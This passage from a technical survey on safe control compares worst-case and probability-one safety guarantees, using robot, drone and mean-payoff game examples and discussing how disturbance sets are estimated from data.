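| Mean payoff: time | NP ∩ coNP | polynomial | NP ∩ coNP |
| Mean payoff: memory | none | none | up to pseudo-polynomial |

NP ∩ coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which either answer has a short proof checkable in polynomial time. For mean payoff, the worst-case problem is in this class and stays there when a requirement on the expected payoff is added. If the worst-case problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so does the combined problem. Whether such an algorithm exists was a long-standing open question when Bruyère and colleagues wrote.

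### When unlimited memory helps

In the shortest-path problem, a controller needs only finite memory. The only fact about the past that matters is the total cost so far, and once that total reaches the threshold, the guarantee has failed. The controller therefore needs to keep track only of whole-number totals below the threshold.

With mean payoff, the running total has no such limit. In the gambling example, a controller with finite memory can use only a fixed maximum K, so it always spends some share of its time on recovery and its expected average stays below 2.5. With unlimited memory, it can keep making the stretches longer, so the share of time spent on recovery shrinks to zero and the expected average is exactly 2.5.

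In other cases the difference is much larger. Bruyère and colleagues describe a machine with two activities. The first gains 2 per step with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. The machine can switch at any time to the second, which loses exactly 1 per step forever. The guaranteed average has to be above −1.5, so the machine can't stay with the first activity forever, because an opponent choosing the outcomes could hold the average at −2.

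A controller with unlimited memory can keep an exact running total and leave as soon as the total is zero or below after any round. Its long-run average is at least zero if it never leaves and −1 if it does, and both meet the guarantee. The controller loses the first round, and so leaves, with probability 0.1. If it wins that round, with probability 0.9, the total later falls back to zero with probability 1/9. It therefore leaves with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. (Bruyère and colleagues use 1/9 for the whole probability, but that figure applies to a controller that has already won once.) A controller that stays averages 1.6 under the random model, so the expected average is 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.08.

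Every controller with finite memory that meets the guarantee gets only −1. Its counter must stop at some maximum, say 1,000, even if the true total is a million. Under the random model, a run of losses long enough to take the counter from its maximum to zero eventually happens with probability one. The controller then has no way to determine whether the true total is near zero, so it has to leave.

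### Several objectives

Clemente and Raskin (2015), in *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives*, settled the complexity for unlimited memory. With one worst-case objective, the problem is still in NP ∩ coNP, even if there are several averages to optimise. With several worst-case objectives, it becomes coNP-complete, which is no harder than guaranteeing several long-run averages without any expected-value condition. If each guarantee need only hold with probability one, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

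Their example is a system that serves two equally likely kinds of task and can switch between two configurations. Configuration 0 is slow but uses little energy, while configuration 1 is fast but uses more. The system must keep its mean time per task to at most 24 units in the worst case and use as little energy as possible on average.

| Policy | Worst-case mean time | Expected mean energy |
|---|---|---|
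| Always configuration 0 | 60 | 3 |
| 1 task in configuration 0, then 3 in configuration 1 | 24 | 14 |
| 5 tasks in configuration 0, then 12 in configuration 1 | 24 | 11.9 |
| Always configuration 1 | 8 | 15 |

Clemente and Raskin give the cycle of one and three tasks. By their cost formula, a cycle of five and twelve tasks meets the same time limit with less energy because the system switches less often, but the system has to count to higher numbers.

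Bruyère and colleagues report that others have applied the idea to priced timed games, in which the exact timing of moves also matters, and they leave for future work systems that the controller can only partly observe. Besides the cost so far and the latest observation, the controller of such a system would have to track which states are possible, to keep the guarantee, and how likely each one is, to do well on average.

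## When do worst-case safety and probability-one safety agree?

In the game between controller and disturbance, a safe policy must avoid failure against every sequence of disturbances in D. Oh and colleagues instead require it to avoid failure with probability one. In a finite model, these requirements are the same if D contains exactly the disturbances with positive probability. They can differ if D is any other set or if the states are continuous. The equivalence also does not extend to tasks where the controller has to reach a goal.

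### Why every possible failure has positive probability

Suppose there are finitely many states, actions and disturbances, and that at every step, whatever has happened before, the support of p is exactly D. If a policy avoids failure against every sequence of disturbances from D, it also avoids failure with probability one, because disturbances outside D have probability zero.

For the converse, suppose that some sequence in D makes the policy fail. The failure happens at a particular step n, so only the first n disturbances matter. If the draws are independent, the probability of those disturbances is

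p(d₀) × p(d₁) × … × p(dₙ₋₁)

This is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. If the policy chooses its actions at random, the product also includes the probabilities of those actions, which are positive too. The policy therefore fails with positive probability. So a policy that avoids failure with probability one also avoids it against every sequence in D.

For example, a robot that always stands still at position 3 of the ledge falls after a push of 1 followed by a push of 2. If the chance of a gust is 0.01 at each step, this happens in the first two steps with probability 0.0001. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) give the same argument and conclude that, for safety, one can treat random events as an opponent's moves.

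The draws need not be independent, but every disturbance in D must remain possible after every history. Suppose gusts on the ledge never come twice in a row. Then a robot that starts at position 2 and always moves +1 never falls, because a gust takes it only to position 1 and the next step is calm. Position 2 still fails the worst-case test, because the opponent could send two gusts in a row. To make the tests agree, the designer can record in the state whether the last step had a gust and allow only calm air after one.

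### Why the probabilities drop out

The proof uses only the fact that each probability is positive. If one engineer puts the chance of a gust at 0.01 and another puts it at 0.2, they will therefore find the same maximal safe set. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that this set depends only on the supports and is computable in polynomial time.

Chatterjee and colleagues use this when several random models are possible and one policy must be safe in all of them. The policy must allow for every disturbance that is possible under any model not yet ruled out by observation. Suppose the robot does not know whether its ledge has gusts. Calm weather never rules out the gusty model, so the robot must stay off positions 1 and 2 however long the calm lasts.

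No policy can get arbitrarily close to certain safety from outside the maximal safe set either. From position 2, two strong gusts make every policy fail, so if the chance of a gust is 0.01, no policy stays safe with probability above 0.9999. In any finite model, the opponent can force a failure from outside the set within some fixed number of steps, so the probability of staying safe has a similar upper limit under every policy. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states more generally that if a controller can bring the probability of safety arbitrarily close to one, it can also make safety certain. According to *Revelations* (2024), a controller that observes only part of the state can also achieve probability one if it can get arbitrarily close.

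### When D and the support differ

Hsu and colleagues state the equivalence on the condition that the support of p is D. On the ledge, the two tests give different results when this condition fails:

| Disturbances | Worst-case safe set | Probability-one safe set |
|---|---|---|
| D and the support both include the gusts | {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} |
| D includes the gusts, but p gives them probability zero | {3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
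| D includes no push above 1, but p allows pushes of 2 at positions 1 and 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} |

The worst-case test is stricter than the probability-one test if D is wider than the support, and weaker if D is narrower. Bruyère and colleagues deliberately allow a wider D because one cannot reasonably assume that a random model includes everything the environment might do. If D and the support each contain disturbances that the other lacks, passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

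An exact match is sufficient for the two kinds of safety to agree, but not always necessary. For example, suppose we added to D a push of 1 at positions 1 and 2, and p gave that push probability zero. The safe set would not change, because the push of 2 is already at least as bad.

### Reaching a goal is different

Suppose a robot at position 3 wants to reach position 5 and tries to move +1 at each step, but a gust cancels the move. If the chance of a gust at each step is 0.01, the robot arrives after about two steps on average. If the chance is 0.99, it still arrives with probability one, after 200 steps on average. But an opponent who controls the gusts can send one at every step and hold the robot at position 3 forever.

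The earlier proof does not apply because a run that never reaches the goal has no step at which it has definitely failed. Any finite number of gusts has positive probability, but the robot could still arrive afterwards. Only an endless series of gusts keeps it from the goal, and such a series has probability zero. Randour makes the same point about the commuter whose train might be delayed forever.

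Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a card game. Someone removes one card from a deck of 52, and the player has to name it. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, but has only one guess. A player who waits until all 51 remaining cards have appeared wins with probability one, after about 230 looks on average. But the same card could come up every time, so no policy wins on every possible run.

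In a second game, someone adds a duplicate of one card instead. The player can look many times and then name the card that appeared most often. More looks bring the chance of winning closer to one, but it never reaches one, because another card may have appeared more often by luck. *Revelations* reports that in models with hidden states, no algorithm can decide in general whether a controller can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to one, although an algorithm can decide whether the controller can reach it with probability exactly one.

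With a deadline, the two tests agree about reaching a goal, just as they do about avoiding a danger. If the robot must reach position 5 within 100 steps, any failure is settled by step 100, and a series of gusts long enough to cause one has positive probability. The robot therefore fails both tests. The commuter's 60-minute limit works the same way.

A designer can also combine the two kinds of guarantee, for example by requiring that the robot never fall on any run and that it reach position 5 with probability one. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies such combinations for requirements on average reward.

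### Continuous states

When disturbances vary continuously, each exact sequence usually has probability zero, so the finite proof does not work. A similar proof uses all the sequences close to the one that fails. Here, a value belongs to the support of a distribution if every interval around it has positive probability. Suppose the safety margin g is continuous and small changes in the disturbances cause only small changes in later states. If one sequence in D leads to a negative margin, so do all sequences close enough to it, and together those have positive probability.

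A policy that switches abruptly between actions can violate this assumption. Suppose the wind leaves a drone at a uniformly random distance between 0 and 1 metre from a marker, and the policy steers into a wall only if the distance is exactly 0.5. The policy fails in the worst case but avoids the wall with probability one. The maximal safe sets can still agree, because another policy never steers into the wall. The sets agree if the support is D, f and g are continuous, and the set of available actions is closed and bounded.

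Closedness matters because a distribution's support lies inside every closed set of probability one, but can include points outside a probability-one set that isn't closed. For example, a uniform draw between 0 and 1 differs from 0.5 with probability one, yet 0.5 is in the support.

Oh and colleagues overlook this at one step of their proof. They consider the set R of states from which a given policy avoids failure with probability one. From any state in R, the next state is also in R with probability one. They conclude that R contains the whole support of the next state, but this follows only if R is closed. They assume that the maximal safe set is closed, but not that R is.

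Their assumptions allow a counterexample to their lemma that no stationary policy is safe with probability one outside the maximal safe set. Suppose a machine jumps at every step to a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, whatever action it takes, and fails only at exactly 0.5. The model also has a separate parking state, which the machine never leaves if it starts there. From 0.3, the machine avoids 0.5 forever with probability one. But 0.5 is in the support of every jump, so by their definition the maximal safe set contains only the parking state and excludes 0.3.

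They also treat every action in the support of a random policy as if the policy took it with positive probability. But a policy that draws its action from a continuous range with only one unsafe value takes the unsafe action with probability zero. Assuming that the next state's distribution varies continuously with the action would fill this gap.

Neither gap makes the filter unsafe, since policies restricted to safe actions still avoid failure with probability one. The gaps affect the claim that no other policies avoid failure with probability one, so in some irregular models a policy outside the restricted class might earn more reward. The proof is correct for finite models.

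Measurability, a more technical condition, ensures that the event "the policy avoids failure forever" has a well-defined probability. Even if the set of safe state-action pairs is well-behaved, the set of states that have a safe action can be less regular. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, therefore allow a wider class of policies, called universally measurable. Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a measurable perfect filter exists.

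### The jump at zero probability

On the ledge, the maximal safe set for probability-one safety is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} when the gust probability ε is exactly zero, and {3, 4, 5} for every ε above zero. The chance of falling, however, changes smoothly with ε. The robot minimizes its chance of ever falling by always moving +1, which gives ε / (1 − ε + ε²) from position 1 and ε² / (1 − ε + ε²) from position 2.

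| Gust probability | Chance of a fall from 1 | Chance of a fall from 2 | Maximal safe set | Best safe return from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 1.1% | {3, 4, 5} | 20.9 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | {3, 4, 5} | 20.1 |
| One in a million | one in a million | one in a trillion | {3, 4, 5} | 20.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 53.3 |

With the rewards from the earlier example, the best safe return rises from 20 to 53.3. Rounding a tiny probability down to zero therefore changes both the safe set and the best policy.

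Data cannot show that a probability is exactly zero. If no gust occurs in a million steps, the gust probability could still be as high as about three in a million per step, at 95% confidence. Probability-one safety therefore requires someone to judge which events are possible, just as worst-case safety does.

Whether this strictness is desirable depends on the stakes. If the gust probability is one in a trillion, a robot that stands at position 2 for 36,000 steps has about a one in 28 million chance of falling. For a cheap robot, avoiding that risk would seldom justify giving up more than half the return. But Hsu and colleagues point out that many safety-critical events are unlikely because they are extreme, so a probabilistic assessment may miss them even when handling them is crucial.

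Although the two tests agree in theory, rare events make it hard to learn the safe set from random experience. If the gust probability is one in a million, 100,000 random steps contain a gust only about 10% of the time. A program that learns from those steps alone would usually label positions 1 and 2 safe. The calculation that tries every disturbance identifies both positions as unsafe in two sweeps, however rare the gusts are.

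### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which gives positive probability to disturbances of any size. If D had to contain all of them, the worst-case safe set would often be empty. For example, a strong enough gust can always blow a drone in a corridor into a wall. The set need not be empty if the machine has a refuge, such as a hangar that the wind cannot reach.

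*Another proof for the equivalence between invariance of closed sets* (Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues, 2007) treats the continuous-time version, in which the noise is Brownian motion. It gives a short proof of a result by Da Prato and Frankowska. The result is that a system stays in a closed set with probability one under all controls exactly when a related deterministic system does so against disturbances of unlimited strength. If the set has a smooth boundary, the noise at the boundary must therefore have no component perpendicular to it for the system to stay inside.

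A machine may never fail even if its worst-case safe set is empty. Suppose a robot starts 5 metres from a cliff on an endless plain and walks away from it at 1 metre per step, while independent Gaussian gusts with a standard deviation of 1 metre push it back or forward. A large enough gust could throw it over the edge from any position, so the worst-case safe set is empty. But the gust needed becomes less likely as the robot gets further away, and the robot's chance of ever falling is below 0.005%.

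The outcome is different if the chance of failure at each step never drops below some positive number. Suppose the gusts in the corridor move the drone sideways with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the walls are 1.945 metres from the middle. Even if the drone can return to the middle before every gust, it hits a wall with a probability of about 0.0001 per step. Its chance of surviving n steps is then at most about 0.9999ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. At ten steps per second, the best possible chances are:

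| Flight time | Steps | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 94% |
| 11.6 minutes | 6,931 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 2.7% |
| 1 day | 864,000 | about 3 in 10³⁸ |

For a 99% chance of surviving the hour, the failure probability per step would have to be below about 0.00000028.

Gao and colleagues state that a controller can keep the state in a region forever, with at least some fixed positive probability from every starting point, only if the region contains a smaller set where it can keep the state with probability one. The endless plain is a counterexample to this as stated, but the result holds for closed, bounded regions if the dynamics are continuous and the available actions form a closed, bounded set. Then some state has the highest chance of staying in the region forever. If that chance is positive, the best action there must lead, with probability one, to states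 with the same chance. The states with this highest chance form a set that the controller never has to leave.

This is why a robot at position 2 of the ledge can have a 99.99% chance of surviving forever, since it will probably reach the safe positions 3 to 5. The corridor has no such safe positions.

A controller can have a high probability of staying safe for a limited time even when the noise is unbounded. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a controller can keep a room between 23 and 28°C for 50 minutes despite Gaussian disturbances, with a probability above 0.98 from any starting temperature in that range.

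One example with no time limit cuts off the Gaussian noise at 1.5 standard deviations in each of two directions, which gives a non-empty safe set. Without the cut-off, about a quarter of the disturbances would fall outside this bound, so the guarantee depends heavily on where the designer sets it.

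## Where does the disturbance set come from?

Under a worst-case guarantee, the machine never fails as long as every disturbance stays in D. Someone has to choose D, and that choice involves judgements about likelihood. A designer who limits the wind in D to 12 metres per second knows that stronger winds exist, but either considers them too rare to matter or plans to keep the drone on the ground when they are forecast.

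### Stating the conditions

The self-driving car industry calls a stated list of such conditions an *operational design domain*. It specifies, for example, on which roads, in what weather and at what times of day a system must work safely. Hsu and colleagues extend the idea to all robots and count the description of uncertainty, whether a set D or a distribution p, as part of the list. In their view, a guarantee only gives the conditions under which a machine will avoid a particular kind of failure, so they reject the common objection that safety guarantees aim at "absolute safety".

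To turn this into a probability of failure, the designer has to know how likely those conditions are to hold. If the machine is safe against everything in D, then

P(failure) ≤ P(at least one disturbance during the mission lies outside D)

Suppose the disturbance has at most a one-in-a-million chance of falling outside D at each step. Over an hour's flight of 36,000 steps, the chance of failure is at most 3.6%, even if the disturbances at different steps depend on each other. The designer can lower this bound by enlarging D, but that may shrink the safe set until the drone has little room to fly.

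### Estimating D from flight data

In the quadrotor experiments of Fisac and colleagues, the drone estimated D from its own flight data. Their model predicts the drone's vertical acceleration from its thrust, and d(x) is the fixed but unknown error of that prediction at state x, which consists of altitude and vertical speed. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the errors. If the model predicts an upward acceleration of 1.0 m/s² and the drone accelerates at 0.7 m/s², then d is −0.3 m/s² at that state.
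2. Fit a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite list of states are jointly normal. The designer makes nearby states likely to have similar errors. For every state, including those the drone has never visited, the process then gives a mean error m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is larger far from the measurements.
3. Set D(x) to the interval from m(x) − zσ(x) to m(x) + zσ(x). For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If the disturbance has several components, D(x) is a box with one interval per component, and each interval has to be wider. With three independent components, z is about 2.39.
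4. Solve the game on a grid, using D(x) at each grid point, to obtain the safety value and the fallback policy.
5. Keep checking D during the flight. New measurements change the probability that d(x) lies in the old D(x). If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over, even if the drone is well inside the computed safe set.

The last step is necessary because solving the game again takes seconds or minutes. Suppose the mean error at some state was 0 and the standard deviation 0.5, so D(x) runs from −0.98 to 0.98. If new measurements move the mean to 0.6 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that d(x) lies in D(x) drops from 95% to 78%. With a threshold of 80%, the fallback policy would take over until the probability recovered.

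Until the next full refit, a surprising measurement shifts the mean but does not increase the standard deviation, which depends only on where the drone took its measurements. The standard deviation can therefore remain too small after large errors, and the check does not detect this.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is a degree of belief about d at one state, given the Gaussian process and the data. It does not mean the drone will meet an error outside D on one step in twenty. Since d is a fixed function, an interval that doesn't contain d at some state will be wrong every time the drone returns there.

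The 95% applies to each state separately, so the probability that D is right along a whole flight can be much lower. If a flight passes through 100 states and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 intervals are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance is 95%. With a Gaussian process, the chance is somewhere in between, depending on how quickly the error varies from state to state.

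Fisac and colleagues prove that D only has to be right at all states with one particular safety value, say 0.8. A drone with a higher value would have to pass through those states before it could fail, and there the fallback policy can stop the value from falling further. The filter could compute the probability that D is right at all states with some value between zero and the drone's present value. If the fallback policy takes over when this probability is 90%, and then stays in control, the drone remains safe forever with probability at least 90%, provided the Gaussian process is a correct model.

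This probability is hard to compute because each level contains infinitely many states, and current numerical methods could handle only about 25 at a time. The flights therefore used a simpler check, the probability that D is right at the present state. If that probability is 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that the fallback policy can keep the safety value from falling at that moment, but this doesn't give the probability that the whole flight is safe.

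### The quadrotor flights

The drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres while it learned to follow a changing target height. In the first experiment, D was ±1.5 m/s² everywhere, and the untrained controller at first let the drone fall. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 60 seconds the drone roughly followed its target, which at times was only 10 centimetres from the floor, and it never crashed.

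In the second experiment, the drone replaced this D with one based on its first 10 seconds of data. The new safe set was too large because the data covered too few states. The measured errors soon approached the edge of D, and the check repeatedly kept the drone from descending. A refit with 20 seconds of data produced a smaller safe set, and the check no longer intervened.

In the third experiment, the researchers set D to ±2 m/s² and switched on a fan while the drone was flying. The fan disturbed the drone most near the floor. The drone hit the floor several times without the check, but with the check it retreated upwards and stayed out of the disturbed air.

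The fan violated the assumption that d depends only on the state, but the check still detected the mismatch. The drone could also retreat to calmer air higher up. Retreating would not have helped if the disturbance had been equally strong everywhere. The paper reports only one flight with the check and one without, which is too few to show how reliable the check is.

### Wind that changes from place to place

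Recomputing the safe set in flight is practical only for systems with few state variables. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) instead prepare for many possible winds before take-off. They assume that the designer knows the strongest possible wind and how much the wind can change per metre. The drone's top speed converts this limit on change over space into a limit on change over time. If the wind changes by at most 0.5 metres per second per metre, and the drone flies at no more than 4 metres per second, then the wind it meets changes by at most 2 metres per second every second.

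They compute a family of safety values before the flight, each for a wind limit that rises at a different rate until it reaches the maximum. During the flight, the drone measures the wind and how fast it is changing. For example, if the wind is 4 metres per second, rising by 1 metre per second every second, and the maximum is 12, the drone has 8 seconds before the wind reaches that maximum. The safety value for that rate indicates whether the drone can reach a refuge in that time without a collision. The refuge must be safe even in the strongest wind, like the open sky above a city.

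They simulated 50 flights between buildings, with stronger wind near the street and ten goals per flight:

| Method | Assumed wind | Flights with a violation | Average closest distance to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | strongest everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| Grid | stays as measured | 96% | 1.09 |
| Grid | rises at the measured rate | 2% | 0.78 |
| Network | stays as measured | 90% | 1.19 |
| Network | rises at the measured rate | 34% | 1.02 |

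When the strongest wind was assumed everywhere, the drone often stayed in its initial safe region. Assuming a rising wind let it get closer to its goals with few violations, at least when the safety value was computed on a grid. When the value was learned by a network instead, many of the violations happened outside the windy areas, so they came from errors in the learned value rather than a poor choice of D.

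In five trials with a real drone, the network version never crashed, while the version that assumed a constant wind crashed four times. The researchers simulated the wind by altering the drone's position readings, so these trials did not test whether the drone could measure real gusts. The method can also fail if the wind starts to rise faster than the drone has recently measured. Always assuming the highest possible rate of increase would avoid this, but Tonkens and colleagues consider it too cautious.

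### Intervals from past errors

*Conformal prediction* turns past prediction errors into an interval without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the interval extends on each side of the prediction by the 95th smallest error. The interval contains the next value with probability at least 95% if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Data from a moving robot usually are not exchangeable, because conditions change and each state depends on earlier actions.

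Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, therefore adjust the allowed failure rate αₖ after every step k:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ)

Here α is the target miss rate, η sets the speed of adjustment, and eₖ is 1 if the last value fell outside its interval (a miss) and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the allowed rate and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. The interval applies to a barrier condition on the robot's distance from an obstacle, not to d itself. The controller takes only actions for which the lower end of the interval satisfies the condition. Estimating each end separately allows a narrower interval where errors are small.

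They prove that over K steps, the average probability of a hit is at least 1 − α − (α₀ + η)/(Kη). If α, α₀ and η are all 0.05, this is 94.8% over 1,000 steps, which allows about 52 misses. The misses can cluster, because a long quiet period narrows the interval just before conditions get worse. A miss does not necessarily cause a collision, but the result gives no probability that a whole run is safe. The proof also requires an infinitely wide interval whenever αₖ falls below zero, and then no action can satisfy the condition.

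They simulated a wheeled robot and a quadrotor with three kinds of noise, in 100 runs for each pairing of robot and noise. All 600 runs with the new intervals were safe. A controller that ignored the noise always failed with the wheeled robot and was safe in only 40% to 45% of the quadrotor runs. Symmetric conformal intervals also prevented every collision but kept the robots further from the obstacle, so the new intervals are less cautious, though they leave less room for an unexpectedly large error.

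### Disturbances that nobody can name

A robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate depends on friction and oil that its cameras cannot measure. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use a *world model* for such tasks. This is a network that compresses camera images into a *latent state*, a list of numbers with no fixed physical meaning, and predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state. A disturbance is a change to that predicted distribution. D contains the changed distributions that meet two conditions:

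- They stay close to the original prediction, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
- They rarely produce latent states unlike those in the training data. Otherwise the opponent could win with physically impossible events.

They set both limits by conformal prediction on whole recordings. For the first limit, they find the largest mismatch between prediction and outcome in each recording and choose a limit that most of these maxima do not exceed. A new recording from the same source stays within the limit at every step with at least a chosen probability. Unlike the Gaussian-process interval, this guarantee covers an entire run. However, the filter changes how the robot acts, so its later runs no longer come from the same source. The real robot had only 50 recordings for calibration, which support a probability of at most 98%.

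To test the size of D, they used a simulated car with known disturbances of its position, for which they could compute the true safe set:

| Disturbance set | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None, average prediction only | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Half the calibrated divergence limit | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated divergence limit | 0.7% | 73.3% |
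| Calibrated, without the condition on unfamiliar states | 0.0% | 75.9% |

In this test, doubling the limit made the filter reject most safe states, while halving it made the filter miss about a quarter of the unsafe ones. In a simulated task where a robot arm slides one block onto another, the full method raised one policy's success rate from 44% to 73%. When the condition on unfamiliar states was removed from the method, the same policy never succeeded.

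When a real robot arm served eggs from three spatula surfaces, modelling the disturbances reduced the safety filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, the robot sampled several possible actions and picked the one with the best predicted outcome. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, up from 7. The method cannot prepare for outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. Seo and Bajcsy enforce both limits only through penalties during training, so the opponent can sometimes exceed them.

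### People as disturbances

The disturbance can also be another person's behaviour, like the other pilot's in the air traffic games. The worst-case assumption caused few false alarms there, but robots often have to work much closer to people.

Suppose a delivery robot must never hit anyone while it is moving. It travels at 1 metre per second and needs 1 second and half a metre to stop. If D allows people to run at 3 metres per second in any direction, the robot has to start braking whenever someone is within 3.5 metres. In a busy corridor it can do little more than stand still or creep forward. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

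A smaller D gives the robot more freedom. If people only walk, at up to 1.5 metres per second, the distance drops to 2 metres. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that narrow D further using traffic rules or observations of a particular person's behaviour. They warn that such filters usually lose the guarantee of safety for all time without further assumptions about people. The filters can also still be too cautious, because they don't account for what the robot will learn about a person in the next few seconds.

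Other filters use a model that predicts how likely each movement is. One of them tracks how well the model has predicted a person's movements so far and plans accordingly. But the robot can still hit someone whose movement had a very low predicted probability. A model trained on ordinary walking has few examples of people suddenly running after a ball, which is when the robot most needs a good prediction.

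People also differ from wind in that they usually try to avoid collisions. A robot that relies on this can move through a crowd, but its safety then depends on the people around it paying attention. To avoid this dependence, many filters assume that people will not react, or even that they will act as opponents. Hsu and colleagues expect that engineers and regulators will have to decide which assumptions about people are acceptable.

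### When reality leaves D

A disturbance outside D ends the guarantee but does not always cause a failure. On the ledge, D allows a push of at most 1 at positions 3 to 5. If a robot at position 5 moves +1 and meets a push of 3, it lands on position 3, which is still safe. If it then moves +1 and meets a push of 2, it lands on position 2, which is outside the safe set but not over the cliff.

A higher safety value therefore often gives some protection against errors in D. For this reason, the filter of Fisac and colleagues replaces an unsafe action with the one that raises the safety value most, although a smaller correction would be enough if D were right.

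They also calculate how long a correct D will stay correct. If d and D change gradually from state to state, this time is at least

(distance from d to the edge of D) / (fastest rate at which that distance can shrink)

For example, if d is 0.5 m/s² inside the edge of D and that distance can shrink by at most 0.25 m/s² each second, D remains valid for at least 2 seconds. A sudden change, such as a motor failure, can make D invalid immediately.

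Even if the machine detects the error and computes a new safe set, the machine may already be outside that set. If the designer of the ledge robot left pushes of 2 out of D, the robot might be working at position 1 when it learns that they occur there. No policy can then guarantee that it will reach the corrected safe set. The robot can only move away from the cliff, and it may fall if a strong gust comes before it reaches that set.

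## Can safety be stated as a probability or a risk measure instead?

Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, object to worst-case safety because disturbances are usually not adversarial. They point out that few storms cause major floods and few vehicles are being chased. A designer who guards against every sequence in D may therefore lose a lot of performance to prevent events that almost never happen. On the ledge, where a gust comes at one step in a hundred, the worst-case constraint reduces the best return from 49.3 to 20.1.

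A designer who knows the distribution p can use it in both the safety requirement and the reward. The requirement may limit the probability of failure, the expected loss from failure, or the average severity of the worst few per cent of runs. Some designers keep an opponent but make part of the outcome random. These requirements usually give the machine more freedom than the game does, but they depend on probabilities that are not required for the game.

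### The greatest probability of staying safe

In *stochastic reachability*, the disturbance is random, and the aim is to find the policy most likely to avoid failure. Abate and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2008, and Summers and Lygeros extended it in 2010 to systems that must also reach a target.

Let Pₙ(x) be the greatest probability of avoiding failure for the next n steps from state x. Inside the failure set it is 0. Elsewhere P₀(x) = 1 and

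Pₙ₊₁(x) = max over u of E[ Pₙ(x′) ]

where x′ is the random next state. The game has a minimum over d where this recursion has an average. On the ledge, the best action is always +1, and a gust probability of 0.01 gives:

| Steps | From position 1 | From position 2 | From positions 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9900 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9900 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9899 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| No limit | 0.9899 | 0.9999 | 1 |

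A requirement of 0.999 therefore admits position 2 but not position 1, and a requirement of 0.98 admits both. Any requirement above 0.9999 gives the worst-case safe set, {3, 4, 5}.

In the mixed problem, a *chance constraint* limits the probability of failure while the designer maximises expected return. Suppose the robot's probability of falling within 100 steps must be at most 0.1%. The robot can then stand at position 3, where it earns 3 per step, and walk back whenever a gust moves it. A fall takes at least three gusts, and the risk over 100 steps is about 0.01%. From position 4, the return is about 29.3, compared with 20.1 under the worst-case constraint.

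The robot can earn even more by stepping down to position 2, collecting the reward of 6 and returning immediately. Each trip adds about 0.02% to the risk, so the limit allows four trips but not a fifth. Whether the robot may step down from position 3 thus depends on how much risk it has already taken, just as the commuter's options depended on the minutes already spent. A safety filter that uses only the present state can't allow four trips and forbid the fifth.

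The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. In *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues put the practical limit for grids at about four continuous state variables. In *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods*, Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2017) report that approximate methods had reached ten, but needed a lot of memory and time. They propose a shortcut that uses the worst-case game. They choose a set E of likely disturbances and find, without a grid, the states from which a controller succeeds against every sequence of disturbances in E.

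If the draws are independent and each lies in E with probability at least β^(1/N), then all N lie in E with probability at least β, so the controller succeeds with at least that probability. With β = 0.99 and 600 steps of Gaussian noise, E must extend 4.3 standard deviations on each side of the mean. This method rejects some states that meet the requirement, because a machine often survives a disturbance outside E.

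### One step, one run or for ever

A safety probability such as 99% is hard to interpret unless the designer states the period it covers. Suppose a car may be over the lane marking with a probability of at most 1% at each of 100 steps. The violations could all occur in the same 1% of runs, or they could be spread out so that every run contains one. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) therefore assesses the worst moment of the whole run, whereas an earlier method it cites limits the risk at each time separately.

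A designer can keep the probability of failure over a run of N steps to at most δ by limiting the probability of failure at each step to δ/N. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This *union bound* holds even if the events depend on each other.

A limit for a fixed period does not guarantee safety over an endless run, where the chance of survival may be zero, as it was for the drone in the corridor, or close to one, as it is for the robot at position 2.

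### Limits on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a cost c as well as a reward. The designer maximises expected return subject to

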